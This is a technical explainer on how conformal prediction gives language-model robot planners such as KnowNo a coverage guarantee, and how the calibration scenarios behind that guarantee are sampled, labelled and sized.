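# Calibration Tasks and Exchangeability in Conformal Robot Planning

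## How a conformal robot planner turns example tasks into a guarantee

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for putting error bounds on a predictive model. It replaces the model's single answer with a set of answers, sized so that the set contains the correct answer at a rate the user picks in advance. Since 2023, roboticists have applied it to robots that take instructions in ordinary language and use a large language model to plan what to do next. Language models often propose wrong actions with high confidence, and people often give ambiguous instructions. Conformal prediction supplies a rule for when the robot should act and when it should ask a person. Under certain conditions, the rule guarantees a rate of success.

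*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced the approach with a system named KnowNo, short for "Know When You Don't Know". Later planners keep its procedure almost unchanged. The guarantee depends on a collection of example tasks with known answers, and on whether the tasks the robot meets later come from the same source as the examples. It does not depend on how good the language model is, so it matters less that the models KnowNo ran on are now obsolete.

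### A planner that answers multiple-choice questions

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens and assigns each a probability. The product of these probabilities over a whole sentence, such as "put the plastic bowl in the microwave", is a poor measure of the model's confidence in that plan because it shrinks as the sentence grows, making longer plans look less likely merely because of their length.

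Ren and colleagues get the planner's confidences by prompting the language model twice. The first prompt describes the scene, gives the instruction and a few worked examples, and asks for four different next steps. The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the five. The second prompt asks for the letter of the correct option, and the probabilities of the five letters serve as the confidences. In simulated tabletop tasks, this multiple-choice format lowered the help rate, the share of steps or tasks in which the robot asks a person. When the instructions had vague quantities ("a few blocks"), a robot calibrated on whole-sentence probabilities asked every time, compared with 79% of the time with multiple choice. When the names of objects were vague, the rate was 32% with whole-sentence probabilities and 18% with multiple choice.

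The guarantee needs the fifth option, "not listed", because it ensures that some letter is always correct. When the robot asks for help and "not listed" is the correct letter, the person supplies the missing action. Without this option, the robot could succeed no more often than the first prompt lists the correct action.

### From example tasks to a threshold

The unit of calibration is the scenario, which consists of an environment, an instruction and the user's intended goal. The goal is included separately because the instruction may be ambiguous. If two bowls are on the counter, "place the bowl in the microwave" could belong to either of two scenarios, depending on which bowl the user means. Ren and colleagues assume that scenarios come from some fixed probability distribution, called the scenario distribution. The method requires samples from this distribution but no knowledge of its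 form.

The procedure then runs as follows.

1. Sample N scenarios independently and label the correct action in each. These form the calibration set.
2. Run the planner on each one and record its nonconformity score, which is one minus the confidence the planner gave to the correct action. In one of KnowNo's examples an apple and a dirty sponge lie on the counter and the user says of one of them that it is rotten and should go. The planner gives 0.56 to putting the apple in the compost bin, which is correct, so the score is 0.44.
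3. Choose an error level ε, the failure rate the user accepts. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position k = ⌈(N+1)(1−ε)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score q̂. With 400 scenarios and ε = 0.15, it is the 341st smallest.
4. Set the threshold to 1 − q̂. In a new scenario, every option with at least this much confidence enters the prediction set.
5. If the set holds exactly one action, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person, who picks the correct action from the set or, if the correct action is missing, stops the robot.

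With very few scenarios, k can exceed N, and then no such score exists. By convention, the set then includes every option. At ε = 0.15, this happens with five scenarios or fewer.

Ren and colleagues illustrate the last two steps with the bowls. A robot stands in front of a metal bowl and a plastic bowl, with a microwave and several bins nearby, and the user asks for "the bowl" to go in the microwave. The planner's confidences are:

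| Option | Confidence | At or above 0.21? |
|---|---|---|
| Put plastic bowl in microwave | 0.44 | yes |
| Put metal bowl in microwave | 0.41 | yes |
| Put plastic bowl in recycling bin | 0.08 | no |
| Put metal bowl in landfill bin | 0.03 | no |

The threshold from calibration is 0.21, so two options remain and the robot asks, "Which one, plastic or metal?" (The original illustration labels 0.21 the quantile, but in the formulas q̂ is 0.79 and 0.21 is 1 − q̂.) A robot that always took its highest-scoring option would have correctly chosen the plastic bowl, by a margin of 0.03. But in KnowNo's experiments with a real robot in an office kitchen, that policy gave a correct plan only 62% of the time, compared with 87% for the robot that asked.

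### Why the set contains the correct action often enough

Coverage is the probability that the prediction set contains the correct action, and the target is 1 − ε. The proof that the procedure reaches this target assumes that the scenarios are exchangeable. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) defines random variables Z₁, …, Zₙ as exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same under every reordering. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are random draws without replacement from a finite list, as when a laboratory writes 500 tasks, shuffles them, calibrates on 400 and tests on the rest. Exchangeable items may depend on one another, but they must all have the same distribution. For the robot, exchangeability means that if the N calibration scenarios and the new one were shuffled together, nobody could do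 better than chance at picking out the new one.

Let s₁, …, s_N be the calibration scores and s_new the score of the correct action in the new scenario. The robot cannot compute s_new because the correct action is unknown, but the proof requires only that s_new exists.

1. The correct action is in the prediction set exactly when s_new ≤ q̂. This just restates that its confidence is at least 1 − q̂.
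2. The N+1 scenarios are exchangeable and the planner scores each by the same fixed rule, so the N+1 scores are exchangeable too.
3. Therefore s_new is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to N+1 among them, with a random draw to settle ties.
4. If its rank is k or lower, at most k − 1 calibration scores rank below it. The k-th smallest calibration score, q̂, is then at least as large as s_new.
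5. So coverage is at least the probability of a rank of k or lower, which is k/(N+1). Since k is (N+1)(1−ε) rounded up, this is at least 1 − ε.

The argument is not specific to robots. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) presents it in essentially the same form for a quite different prediction problem.

With 400 scenarios and ε = 0.15, the bound is 341/401, or 85.04%. The "+1" is there because the new score takes up a place in the ranking. Leaving it out would select the 340th score and lower the bound only slightly, to 84.8%. The difference is larger with 20 scenarios. If no scores tie, the uncorrected rule picks the 17th score and covers 81% of new scenarios, while the corrected rule picks the 18th and covers 86%. It is worth checking whether a calibration includes this correction. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) restates KnowNo's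 procedure for its own planner but gives the plain 1 − ε quantile in the algorithm, without the correction.

If the new task comes from a different setting than the calibration tasks, line 2 fails, and so does line 3. Suppose someone calibrates the robot in a laboratory kitchen and then moves it to a home where people give vaguer instructions. Correct actions now tend to receive lower confidence and therefore higher scores, which land above rank k more than 15% of the time. If every new score exceeded every calibration score, coverage would be zero. Lines 1 and 4 would still be true, and the software would still produce prediction sets that look normal. In a home with clearer instructions, scores would tend to be lower, so coverage would exceed the target and the robot would ask more questions than the target requires.

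*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) quantifies how much the guarantee can weaken when exchangeability fails. Its proof adds a term that averages total variation distances, where the total variation distance between two distributions is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one event. Each distance compares the distribution of the list of N+1 scores with its distribution after the new item swaps places with one of the others. The term therefore depends on how much the scores have shifted, however different the scenes look. A new kitchen full of unfamiliar objects does not weaken the guarantee if the planner's scores there follow the same distribution as before. Checking this requires scores from the new kitchen, and computing each score requires a labelled correct action.

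### What the guarantee leaves open

The proof does not depend on the quality of the language model. Angelopoulos and colleagues stress that coverage holds even for an extremely poor model, and Ren and colleagues observed this when they swapped language models in the kitchen tasks. GPT-3.5 was biased towards options D and E over A and B regardless of content. After calibration it still produced a correct plan 87% of the time against a target of 85%, the same rate as the better model, PaLM-2L. But the robot had to ask for help in 86% of the tasks with GPT-3.5, compared with 67% with PaLM-2L.

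Suppose a planner has learned nothing and gives each of the five options a confidence of 0.2. Every calibration score is then 0.8, so the confidence threshold is 0.2 and every prediction set contains all five options. Coverage is perfect, but the robot asks for help every time. A buyer can therefore learn very little from the coverage figure without also seeing the help rate.

More accurate confidences reduce how often the robot asks for help. If they equal the true probabilities, the prediction sets are on average the smallest that any method with the same coverage could produce. Smaller sets don't always mean fewer questions, though, because the robot asks one question whether the set contains two actions or five. Wang and colleagues aim to lower the help rate directly by fine-tuning the language model with a penalty for sets that contain the correct action plus a strong alternative. They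 then calibrate the fine-tuned model in the usual way.

The order of those two steps matters because line 2 requires a fixed scoring rule. If an engineer tries ten prompts on the calibration set and keeps the one with the best scores, the argument no longer holds, because the chosen prompt suits those N scenarios better than it will suit the next one. For this reason, Angelopoulos and colleagues keep the data that shape the scoring rule separate from the data that set the threshold.

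The 85% guarantee is marginal, which means that it averages over the draw of the calibration set as well as over new scenarios. KnowNo tightens the error level somewhat so that the guarantee holds, with high probability, for the one calibration set its users have. The guarantee also averages over all kinds of scenarios together, so the rate for bowls alone, or for drawers alone, may be below 85%.

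In one KnowNo example, a user asks the robot to put the soda in the drawer, but there are two drawers. The prediction set contains only the top one because the language model is biased towards top drawers, so the robot acts without asking. The user meant the top drawer in that trial, but the other drawer was equally likely in the experiment's scenario distribution. Had the user meant that one, the robot would have failed without detecting any uncertainty. The guarantee allows such failures as part of the 15% and does not constrain how they are distributed.

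### A task with several steps counts once

Most useful tasks take several steps, but the proof does not allow each step to count as a separate calibration item, so a hundred five-step tasks do not yield 500 items. The steps are not exchangeable with the next step the robot will meet, because what it faces at step three depends on what it did at steps one and two. Steps from one task therefore resemble each other more than they resemble steps from other tasks, and long tasks contribute more of them. Even if the steps were exchangeable, the guarantee would apply to each step rather than to the whole task. With 85% coverage at each of three steps, and independent errors, all three sets would contain the correct action only 61% of the time.

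KnowNo instead treats each whole task as one item. The planner works through each calibration task, taking the correct action at each step, and the task's score is one minus the lowest confidence that any correct action received. If the three correct actions received confidences of 0.70, 0.35 and 0.90, the score is 0.65. The rank proof then applies unchanged, with tasks in place of single decisions. Coverage now means that the prediction set contains the correct action at every step.

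The robot can build its prediction sets one step at a time, without seeing the whole task first, by applying the same threshold at every step. This works because the lowest confidence across the steps is above the threshold exactly when the confidence at every step is.

The calibration tasks all follow correct actions, so a robot that errs at step one ends up in situations that calibration never included. Ren and colleagues address this problem by considering what the prediction set can contain at each step. If it contains only the correct action, the robot takes it. If it contains the correct action among others, the person picks the correct one. In both cases the robot stays in situations that calibration covered. If the correct action is missing, the task has already failed. The bound limits how often tasks reach that point, so what happens afterwards cannot raise the failure rate.

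In a test of this method, a robot arm sorted three toy foods onto two plates according to a person's tastes, only some of which the prompt revealed. With a target of 75%, the robot planned correctly in 76% of 50 trials and finished the task in 74%. It asked for help in 58% of steps and 92% of trials, which is a lot for a fairly modest target. Part of the reason is that a single hard step determines the score for the entire task.

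*ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, 2026) tests the same idea on a larger scale, with software agents that follow written directions through scanned buildings. It also keeps one worst-step score per episode, after rescaling each step's score by the agent's confidence. Over 300 random splits of the same pool of episodes, average whole-route coverage stayed within 0.0017 of the target in every condition, which closely matches what the rank proof implies. When the calibration and test episodes came from different buildings, coverage was lower and mostly missed the target.

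Feliren and colleagues also compared their method, which uses one score per episode, with pooling steps. For one agent and a target of 90%, pooling covered the correct action in 85.4% of steps and their method in 96.5%. I would not attribute the whole gap to pooling, because the comparison also moved from familiar to unfamiliar buildings. The higher coverage again had a considerable drawback, as the average set grew from 2.6 actions to 6.7.

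### From coverage to finished tasks

Coverage is a property of the planner's prediction sets, but the user wants the robot to complete a task, such as putting the soda in the right drawer. Three further conditions are needed to get from coverage to task success, and calibration doesn't guarantee any of them.

The person must answer truthfully and correctly whenever the robot asks for help. The text that describes the scene to the language model must match the actual scene, since KnowNo's guarantee assumes the object detector's output is correct. The robot must also be able to carry out the action it has chosen. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024), which extends the approach to teams of robots, includes this condition in its claim with the words "assuming successful execution of robot skills". In KnowNo's kitchen, the robot's movements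 succeeded about 86% of the time, so although it planned correctly in 87% of the tasks, it finished only 76%, below the 85% the user had asked for.

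## Where calibration scenarios come from and how they are labelled

The 85% target in KnowNo's kitchen applied to a specific set of tasks. Each task had three objects on the counter, chosen from 18 kinds, and a request of one of seven types. Ren and colleagues drew both the calibration and test tasks from this set, so exchangeability held by design.

The method needs only samples from the scenario distribution, but for these planners researchers defined the distribution themselves, as a sentence template, a list of missions or simulator settings. The guarantee covers tasks that arise in the same way, so anyone who wants to rely on a calibration has to find out which template, missions or settings it used.

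### Templates for blocks, toy food and kitchen errands

KnowNo's simulated table always holds three blocks and three bowls in random positions. A program fills in a template with a verb, a quantity or colour, an object, a position and a target to produce goals such as putting two blocks in the blue bowl. It then rewords the goal as a vaguer instruction. Ren and colleagues built a separate scenario distribution for each kind of vagueness. For vague attributes, the program may call a bowl a "receptacle" or describe yellow as "gold". For vague numbers, it replaces two or three with "a few", "some", "a handful of" or "a couple of". For vague positions, it uses "next to" or a similar phrase for any of four directions.

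The robot asked for help in 18% of tasks with vague attributes, 69% with vague positions and 79% with vague numbers. The language model and the table were the same in each case, so a help rate reflects the scenario distribution at least as much as the planner. The template also allows "a couple of blocks" to mean three blocks, so the distribution doesn't represent a user who always means two.

In the toy-food task, all the preferences come from one simulated person, who likes 14 of the 28 items and dislikes the rest. The prompt reveals ten of these preferences, and the language model has to guess the others. The person mostly likes healthy food, including fruit, but dislikes peaches. Every table holds either two liked items and one disliked item or the reverse, so the robot never sorts three liked or three disliked items. This rule excludes 728 of the 3,276 possible sets of three items, or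 22%. The 75% target therefore applies to mixed tables sorted for one simulated person. A real person with other tastes would produce a different scenario distribution, even with the same toys.

The kitchen tasks are more varied. The instruction types, all equally likely, are:

| Type | Example | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | "Bring me a Coke" | The Coke |
| Creative | "I want a healthy fruit to munch on" | The apple |
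| Several answers | "Bring me a cola" | Coke or Pepsi |
| Creative, several answers | "Bring me something with a kick" | RedBull or jalapeño chips |
| Spatially ambiguous | "Put the Coke in the drawer" | The drawer the user has in mind |
| Unsafe | "Place the bowl in the microwave" | The plastic bowl, not the metal one |
| Pronoun puzzle | "I don't want to use it for cleaning any more" | Throwing away the sponge, not the chips |

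GPT-4 generated the two creative task types, which make up about 29% of the tasks. The proof holds for instructions from any author, provided that later instructions come from the same author. But if planners handle model-written requests more easily than human ones, which seems plausible, calibrating on model-written requests sets the threshold too high for human users.

KnowNo's last setting has two fixed robot arms with limited reach, and the ambiguity often concerns which arm to use. For example, a person asks for a mango "next to the bin" when there is a bin on each side. Ren and colleagues made the instructions ambiguous on purpose, and the robot asked for help in 92% of tasks and planned 84% of them correctly. This is a sensible way to test whether a robot detects ambiguity, but the 92% figure doesn't indicate how often the robot would interrupt someone in ordinary use.

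*Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) reused the kitchen mix for a planner that looks up worked examples of reasoning before it chooses. The researchers also built a version with more hazards, adding trays, pans, phones, clothes, an oven and a deep fryer. For example, a user might ask the robot to put a tray in the oven when one of the trays is plastic. On a test set of only these safety-critical tasks, KnowNo with GPT-4 reached 83% success, close to its 85% target, but 64% of its prediction sets contained an unsafe option, compared with 7% on the mixed test set. Success means only that the set includes what the user wants, so the guarantee does not stop the robot from offering a dangerous alternative. How often it does so depends on how many hazards the researchers put into the mix.

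### Simulated households and grid worlds

S-ATLAS, the planner in *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction*, works in AI2-THOR, a simulator of household rooms. A typical mission is to carry a tomato and an apple to the sink. Some missions also forbid an action, such as one robot ever picking up a knife. Of the 110 test missions, 27 involve one robot, 55 involve three, and 28 involve ten or fifteen.

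Scenarios in S-ATLAS do not include a hidden goal, because the instruction states the goal in full. The planner can still make mistakes, such as reaching for a water bottle before the fridge is open, but it never has to work out which bottle the user meant. KnowNo's guarantee, by contrast, largely concerns vague instructions, so the two systems' success and help rates are not comparable, even when their targets are the same.

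Wang, Tong and colleagues (2023) leave even less vague in *Conformal Temporal Logic Planning using Large Language Models*. Their planner, HERACLEs, takes missions that combine sub-tasks in ordinary English with temporal logic, a formal notation for requirements about order, such as delivering a pen only after an apple or a drink. To generate a scenario, they choose an easy, medium or hard mission with probabilities 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, then pick a formula at random from a preset list of hundreds at that level. Easy missions have one sub-task and hard ones have four to six. In the main comparisons, all missions involve the same six objects: two cans of Coke, a water bottle, a pen, a tin can and an apple.

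Wang and colleagues calibrated CoFineLLM, the fine-tuned planner, in the BabyAI-Text grid world. The agent moves through 36 open cells containing keys, balls, boxes and doors. The generator draws the number, colour and position of these objects uniformly. The agent receives one of four kinds of task with equal probability, from going to an object to placing one object next to another. The instructions are again explicit ("put the yellow ball next to the red key"). The guarantee covers grids from this generator, but not a later test on a different kind of grid with cars and traffic cones.

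S-ATLAS and HERACLEs also assume that every scenario is feasible. In a real home, people sometimes ask for milk when there is none, and neither guarantee covers such a request.

### Collecting tasks from the people who will use the robot

The obvious source of scenarios for a home robot is the home where it will work. Ren and colleagues envision a data-collection phase in which the robot interacts with its user, who tells it what each request meant. They did not do this for KnowNo, whose experiments all use the constructed distributions described above.

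Such a phase would replace an invented distribution with the household's own, but it would have problems that a template avoids. Requests in one home depend on earlier ones. A person who has asked for a mug is likely to ask the robot to wash it later, so 100 consecutive requests are not 100 independent draws. People who know that a robot is recording them may also choose their words more carefully than they will a month later.

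During this phase, the user would have to state the goal of every request, even when it seems obvious. If the robot recorded goals only when it asked a question, the calibration set would contain only requests where the planner was uncertain. It would omit the requests that the planner confidently misinterpreted, which are the most important failures to count in calibration.

### Choices that are easy to overlook

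The help rate depends heavily on the proportion of ambiguous instructions. Liang and colleagues tested KnowNo on two sets of kitchen tasks, one with only clear instructions and the other with only ambiguous ones. With GPT-4, the robot asked for help in 36.5% of the clear tasks and 85.5% of the ambiguous ones. At these rates, it would ask for help in about 41% of tasks if one instruction in ten were ambiguous, and in about 81% if nine in ten were.

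Readers can sometimes work out the proportion of unambiguous tasks from published results. Liang and colleagues report how often each planner asked for help on unambiguous tasks. For the ordinary kitchen test set, these rates are whole multiples of 1/63, so apparently 63 of the 200 tasks were unambiguous. The same reasoning gives 78 of 200 for the version with extra hazards.

The proportion of ambiguous tasks does not fully describe a test set, however. With GPT-4, KnowNo succeeded in 95% of the clear tasks and 93.5% of the ambiguous ones, but in only 83% of the ordinary test set, which mixes clear and ambiguous tasks. No mixture of two rates above 93% can average 83%, and with 200 tasks in each set, a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The clear and ambiguous sets were probably easier than the ordinary one for some other reason.

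The mix of difficulty matters just as much. Wang and colleagues compared HERACLEs with SayCan, an earlier planner that always takes its highest-scoring action. With GPT-3.5, SayCan planned 96% of the easy missions correctly, 40% of the medium ones and 14% of the hard ones. With these missions weighted 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7 respectively, its overall rate is 33%. Swapping the easy and hard weights would raise it to 74% without any change to the planner. A conformal planner can hold its average success rate steady under either mix if someone calibrates it on that mix, but its threshold and help rate would differ.

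Wording is part of the scenario too. In HERACLEs, the user can write the same delivery of four objects as four separate sub-tasks or as one long sub-task. At a 90% target with the model Llama 2-13b, the planner asked for help 10% of the time with four sub-tasks and 85% of the time with one. These are averages over ten trials of a single simple mission, so the exact figures don't mean much, but the direction is hardly in doubt. A calibration set written by engineers who split their requests into short sub-tasks would not represent a user who puts everything into one.

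Most of the generators sample uniformly, but the resulting distribution depends on what they sample uniformly over. KnowNo's template has three phrases for one item ("a", "one" and "a single of") and two for a pair ("two" and "a pair of"). Drawing uniformly from the phrases therefore produces single items more often than pairs, while drawing a goal uniformly and then a phrase for it produces both equally often. Ren and colleagues describe the distribution as uniform over phrases, but the sample program they print draws the goal first.

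Uniformly sampled goals also don't reflect the habits of individual users. Suppose that one task in ten doesn't specify which of two drawers to use, and that the planner always picks the top one without asking. If each drawer is equally likely to be the right one, as in KnowNo's generator, these tasks add 5 percentage points to the failure rate. They add nothing for a user who always means the top drawer, and 10 points for a user who always means the other one.

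Finally, some scenarios are missing because the equipment could not handle them. The object detector in the toy-food task often confused dark items such as peanut butter and a meat patty, so Ren and colleagues avoided putting such items in the same scene. They put clear tape on some items, including the toy donut and waffle, so that the suction gripper could hold them. For some of the hard kitchen tasks, including the bowl in the microwave, they gave the robot the object positions and a scripted movement.

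These are normal steps in a laboratory, and their effect on the average may be small. By my count from the published sampling rule, peanut butter and the meat patty would have appeared together on about 1% of tables. But the omissions systematically remove cases in which the text given to the language model would have been wrong, and a home will contain many such cases.

### From a scenario to a labelled answer

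In KnowNo, labelling a scenario takes the following steps.

1. The generator draws the objects, the goal and the instruction. The labeller knows the goal, while the language model receives only the objects and the instruction.
2. The planner produces its five lettered options, including "not listed".
3. The labeller compares the options with the goal and records the letter of the correct one.
4. In a multi-step task, the scene advances as if the robot had taken the correct action, and steps 2 and 3 repeat.

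Each label is a letter chosen from a list of options that has already been generated, so it means nothing without that list. A different language model will generate different options, which someone must label again. This is quick if the calibrators recorded each goal in words. Otherwise, they have to guess what the imaginary user wanted.

The comparison in step 3 requires judgement. In one of KnowNo's printed prompts, the counter has a top drawer and a middle drawer, and the user wants the Coke in "the drawer". The language model offers the top drawer and the "bottom" drawer. If the user means the middle one, the labeller has to decide whether "bottom" is a clumsy name for it or whether the answer is "not listed". Another option is to pick up the Coke, which is a reasonable first step towards either drawer. In another example, the user asks for a healthy snack, and the correct answers include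 the apple and the multigrain chips but not the rice chips. Two careful labellers could easily disagree about these cases, and the threshold depends on what they decide.

A labeller needs to know the user's goal, because the scene and the words "put the Coke in the drawer" don't determine which drawer is right. When a template generates the scenario, the goal is available because the program samples it first. In the toy-food task, the labeller can consult the invented list of preferences. In a home, only the user knows the goal, so an outside annotator working from recordings would have to ask or guess.

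"Not listed" is the correct answer more often when the language model is worse at proposing actions. In one S-ATLAS experiment, GPT-3.5 proposed four joint actions for a whole team of robots. The proposals contained a valid action in 95% of steps with one robot, 85% with two, 48% with three and 20% with ten. A calibration set for the ten-robot team would consist mostly of "not listed" labels. The guarantee would still hold, but only because a person would supply most of the plan.

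S-ATLAS avoids the problem by giving the language model a fixed menu of 28 actions, formed by combining each skill with the objects and places it applies to. HERACLEs uses a menu of 17 and CoFineLLM a menu of six. The correct action is then always on the menu, and its label stays valid when the language model changes. However, the robot can do nothing outside the menu, which is a more serious limitation in a kitchen than in a grid world.

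### Several acceptable actions

If a user asks for something to drink and the counter holds tea, RedBull and Pepsi, any of them will do. But the nonconformity score requires a single correct action. Ren and colleagues therefore have the labeller list every acceptable option, then use the one in which the planner has the most confidence. If the confidences are 0.5 for the tea, 0.2 for the Pepsi and 0.1 for the RedBull, the tea becomes the correct action and the score is 0.5.

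The rank proof still holds because the same rule applies to every scenario, including the new one. It guarantees that, at the target rate, the prediction set contains the acceptable action the planner scores highest, and therefore at least one acceptable action.

Picking an acceptable option at random would also be valid, but it would sometimes pick the RedBull, with a score of 0.9. Higher scores lower the threshold, so the robot would ask more questions to cover an answer that nobody specifically wanted. Even with the better rule, the robot asks some unnecessary questions. If both the tea and the Pepsi pass the threshold, it asks which one to bring, although the user doesn't mind.

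In a multi-step task, the rule also restricts the person who answers. Suppose the robot must pick up three blocks in any order. During calibration, the robot always takes the acceptable action with the highest confidence, so the task follows one path. If a user later chooses a different acceptable block, the next step may be one that calibration never included. KnowNo therefore shows the options in order of confidence and asks the person to take the first acceptable one. S-ATLAS requires the same of its users. This is an odd request to make of users, but the guarantee for multi-step tasks depends on it.

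If the labeller mistakenly leaves the planner's top-ranked action off the list of acceptable actions, the score is too high and the robot becomes more cautious. Wrongly including that action makes the score too low, so the robot acts when it should ask.

Whether a request has one acceptable answer or several can depend entirely on the user. In Liang and colleagues' data, "bring me that soda" refers to a particular drink even when two are on the counter, while "bring me a cola" allows either. They record what the user intends separately from everything the instruction permits. They also tried calibrating the planner to identify the full list of permitted actions, but the prediction sets became so large that they preferred the single-answer method.

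### Labels from people, programs and models

People worked out the correct plans for S-ATLAS and HERACLEs by hand. Labelling each of KnowNo's calibration sets took between one and a half and four hours. People can judge which snack is healthy or which tray is safe, but labelling long missions by hand is slow, and people make mistakes.

A program labels scenarios faster and more consistently when it can check the goal directly, such as whether the yellow ball is next to the red key or whether the pen arrived after the apple. Wang and colleagues used 4,800 scenarios to train, calibrate and test CoFineLLM, each with a correct action at every step. A grid world is well suited to computing these actions automatically. But a program that outputs one shortest route will mark an equally short route as wrong unless it lists the alternatives. It is also limited to goals that its programmers could define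 precisely.

Both methods can produce errors, and the effect of an error depends on where it falls. Take the earlier example of 400 scenarios with an error level of 0.15, where the threshold is the 341st smallest score. Suppose a labeller mistakenly chooses an option in which the planner has almost no confidence in 20 randomly selected scenarios. Those 20 scores move to the top of the ranking. The threshold is then the 341st smallest score among the 380 correctly labelled scenarios, which gives coverage of 341/381, or 89.5%. The robot asks for help more often than it needs to, but it does not fail more often.

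A language model that writes the labels is likely to err in the opposite direction, because it tends to make the same mistakes as the planner. Suppose that in 40 of the 400 scenarios the planner is confidently wrong and the labelling model agrees with it. The true scores of these 40 would have been at the top of the ranking, but the wrong labels put them at the bottom and move all the others up 40 places. The 341st smallest recorded score is then only the 301st smallest true score, and coverage falls to 301/401, or 75%. The software would give no warning, and coverage measured on a test set labelled by the same model would still be 85%.

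More generally, let η be the share of scenarios in which the labelling model is wrong. Calibration guarantees that the prediction set contains the model's label with probability at least 1 − ε. The set can miss the correct action only if it misses the model's label or if that label is wrong, so:

coverage of the correct action ≥ 1 − ε − η

The example with 40 wrong labels shows that coverage can fall to this bound. In the extreme case, the planner labels its own calibration set by treating its highest-scoring option as correct. That option was right in 62% of KnowNo's kitchen tasks, which makes η 0.38 and lowers the coverage guarantee from a nominal 85% to 47%.

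When the answer follows from the scene, such as which bowl can go in the microwave, current language models would make far fewer mistakes than the ones in these experiments. But no improvement in the model will let it determine which drawer the user has in mind. For ambiguous requests like this, which are the main reason for having a robot that asks, a model-written label is a guess about a person. A calibrator who uses model-written labels should have people who know the goals relabel a random sample, use it to estimate η, and lower ε to compensate. With η at 5%, a true target of 85% requires calibrating for 90%, plus some margin because the estimate of η is uncertain.

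Machine-written text does much less harm in the prompt than in the label. In *Introspective Planning*, Liang and colleagues gave a language model the correct options, supplied by people, and had it explain why they were correct. The planner later retrieves the most relevant explanations. They also tested Auto-CoT, an earlier method in which the model writes explanations without being given the correct options. With GPT-3.5 on the tasks with extra hazards, Auto-CoT succeeded 44% of the time, a plain prompt without explanations 69.5%, and their own method 91%. None of these three results used conformal prediction. If they had calibrated Auto-CoT with human labels, its bad explanations would have raised the help rate but left the guarantee intact.

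The retrieved examples need to come from different tasks than the calibration set. The knowledge base and the calibration set in this work hold 400 tasks each. If a task appeared in both, the planner would retrieve the answer to that task during calibration and score far better than it could on new tasks.

### What to state about a scenario distribution

A prose description is often too imprecise to rebuild a generator from. Ren and colleagues say in the main text of the KnowNo paper that the blocks are green, yellow and blue. In the appendix they list red, yellow and green, and then explain how instructions rename blue. Liang and colleagues repeat the appendix version. The discrepancy probably doesn't affect the results, but it would matter to someone who had to show that a new test set came from the same distribution. For the kitchen and two-armed tasks, Ren and colleagues put the full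 list online, which is the better practice.

Someone who publishes or sells a calibration should state at least the following:

- the program or the complete list that produced the scenarios, with the probability of each type and the number actually drawn;
- who wrote the instructions, and which model if a model wrote them;
- whose goals they express, how many people that includes, and whether those people exist;
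- the share of instructions with more than one reasonable reading, and how the authors chose the intended one;
- every object, combination of objects or kind of request that they left out, and why;
- whether the scene descriptions came from the robot's own perception or from someone who already knew what was there;
- who labelled the scenarios, what rules they followed, how often a second labeller disagreed, and how many labels were "not listed";
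- how they treated scenarios with several acceptable actions, and what the person answering the robot has to do as a result;
- whether any calibration scenario also served to write the prompt, fill a knowledge base or train the model;
- the success rate and the help rate for each type of scenario, so that a buyer whose users make different requests can reweight them.

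## How many calibration scenarios are needed and what they cost

Guaranteeing a given success rate requires a minimum number of calibration scenarios. Above that minimum, a larger set makes the robot's true success rate more predictable and lets the robot meet the same guarantee with fewer questions. Researchers have calibrated language-model planners with as few as 20 scenarios and as many as 400.

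### The smallest usable set

Calibration picks the k-th smallest of N scores, where k = ⌈(N+1)(1−ε)⌉, so k must not exceed N. Because N is a whole number, the rounding doesn't affect this condition, which becomes (N+1)(1−ε) ≤ N. Rearranged, it is:

N ≥ (1−ε)/ε

A 90% target therefore needs at least 9 scenarios, a 95% target 19 and a 99% target 99.

The limit follows from the ranking argument. With N calibration scenarios, the new scenario's score is the highest with probability 1/(N+1), and then no calibration score can cover it. With 9 scenarios this happens one time in ten, which is the highest failure rate a 90% target allows. With 8 it happens one time in nine, which is too often, so the prediction set has to include every option.

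KnowNo would then show the user all five options for every request, and S-ATLAS would show all 28 actions at every step, leaving the user to do all the planning. Software can hide this problem by using the largest available score whenever k exceeds N. The prediction sets then look normal, but coverage is too low. With ten scenarios and a 95% target, coverage would be 10/11, or 91%.

### One calibration set for many tasks

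The marginal guarantee averages over calibration sets. Suppose a thousand engineers each calibrate an identical robot for an 85% target, each with their own sample of scenarios, and each robot then does one task. About 850 of the tasks should succeed. But a household has one robot, which uses the same threshold for thousands of tasks. If its calibration scenarios were unusually easy, the threshold is too high, and the robot will act too readily until someone recalibrates it.

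Ren and colleagues point out that, strictly, the marginal guarantee requires a fresh calibration set for every new task, and Liang and colleagues note that this could take too many resources. At KnowNo's labelling speed, a fresh set of 400 single-step scenarios takes an hour and a half and would be used only to decide whether to ask one question. Even the minimum of 9 scenarios for a 90% target takes two minutes, so asking the user every time would be quicker.

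The alternative is a dataset-conditional guarantee, which applies to the one calibration set the user has. Coverage is at least 1 − ε with probability 1 − δ over the draw of that set, so δ is the risk of drawing a set that gives lower coverage.

To calculate this risk, let F(s) be the share of all scenarios in the scenario distribution whose score is at most s. The true coverage of a calibrated robot is then F(q̂). If no scores tie, the values F(s₁), …, F(s_N) are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the planner or the tasks. Since q̂ is the k-th smallest score, true coverage behaves like the k-th smallest of N uniform random numbers. Its distribution is:

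true coverage ~ Beta(k, N+1−k)

Across random draws of N calibration scenarios, coverage has mean k/(N+1), as in the marginal guarantee, and variance of about ε(1−ε)/(N+2). Halving the standard deviation therefore takes about four times as many scenarios. Ties between scores can only raise coverage.

Angelopoulos and colleagues state this result for independent draws from one distribution, a stronger condition than the exchangeability that suffices for the marginal guarantee. Duchi's *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* gives newer proofs that the coverage from a fixed calibration set is close to its target with high probability.

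True coverage is below a value c exactly when at least k of the N uniform numbers are below c. The binomial function in any spreadsheet gives the probability of this.

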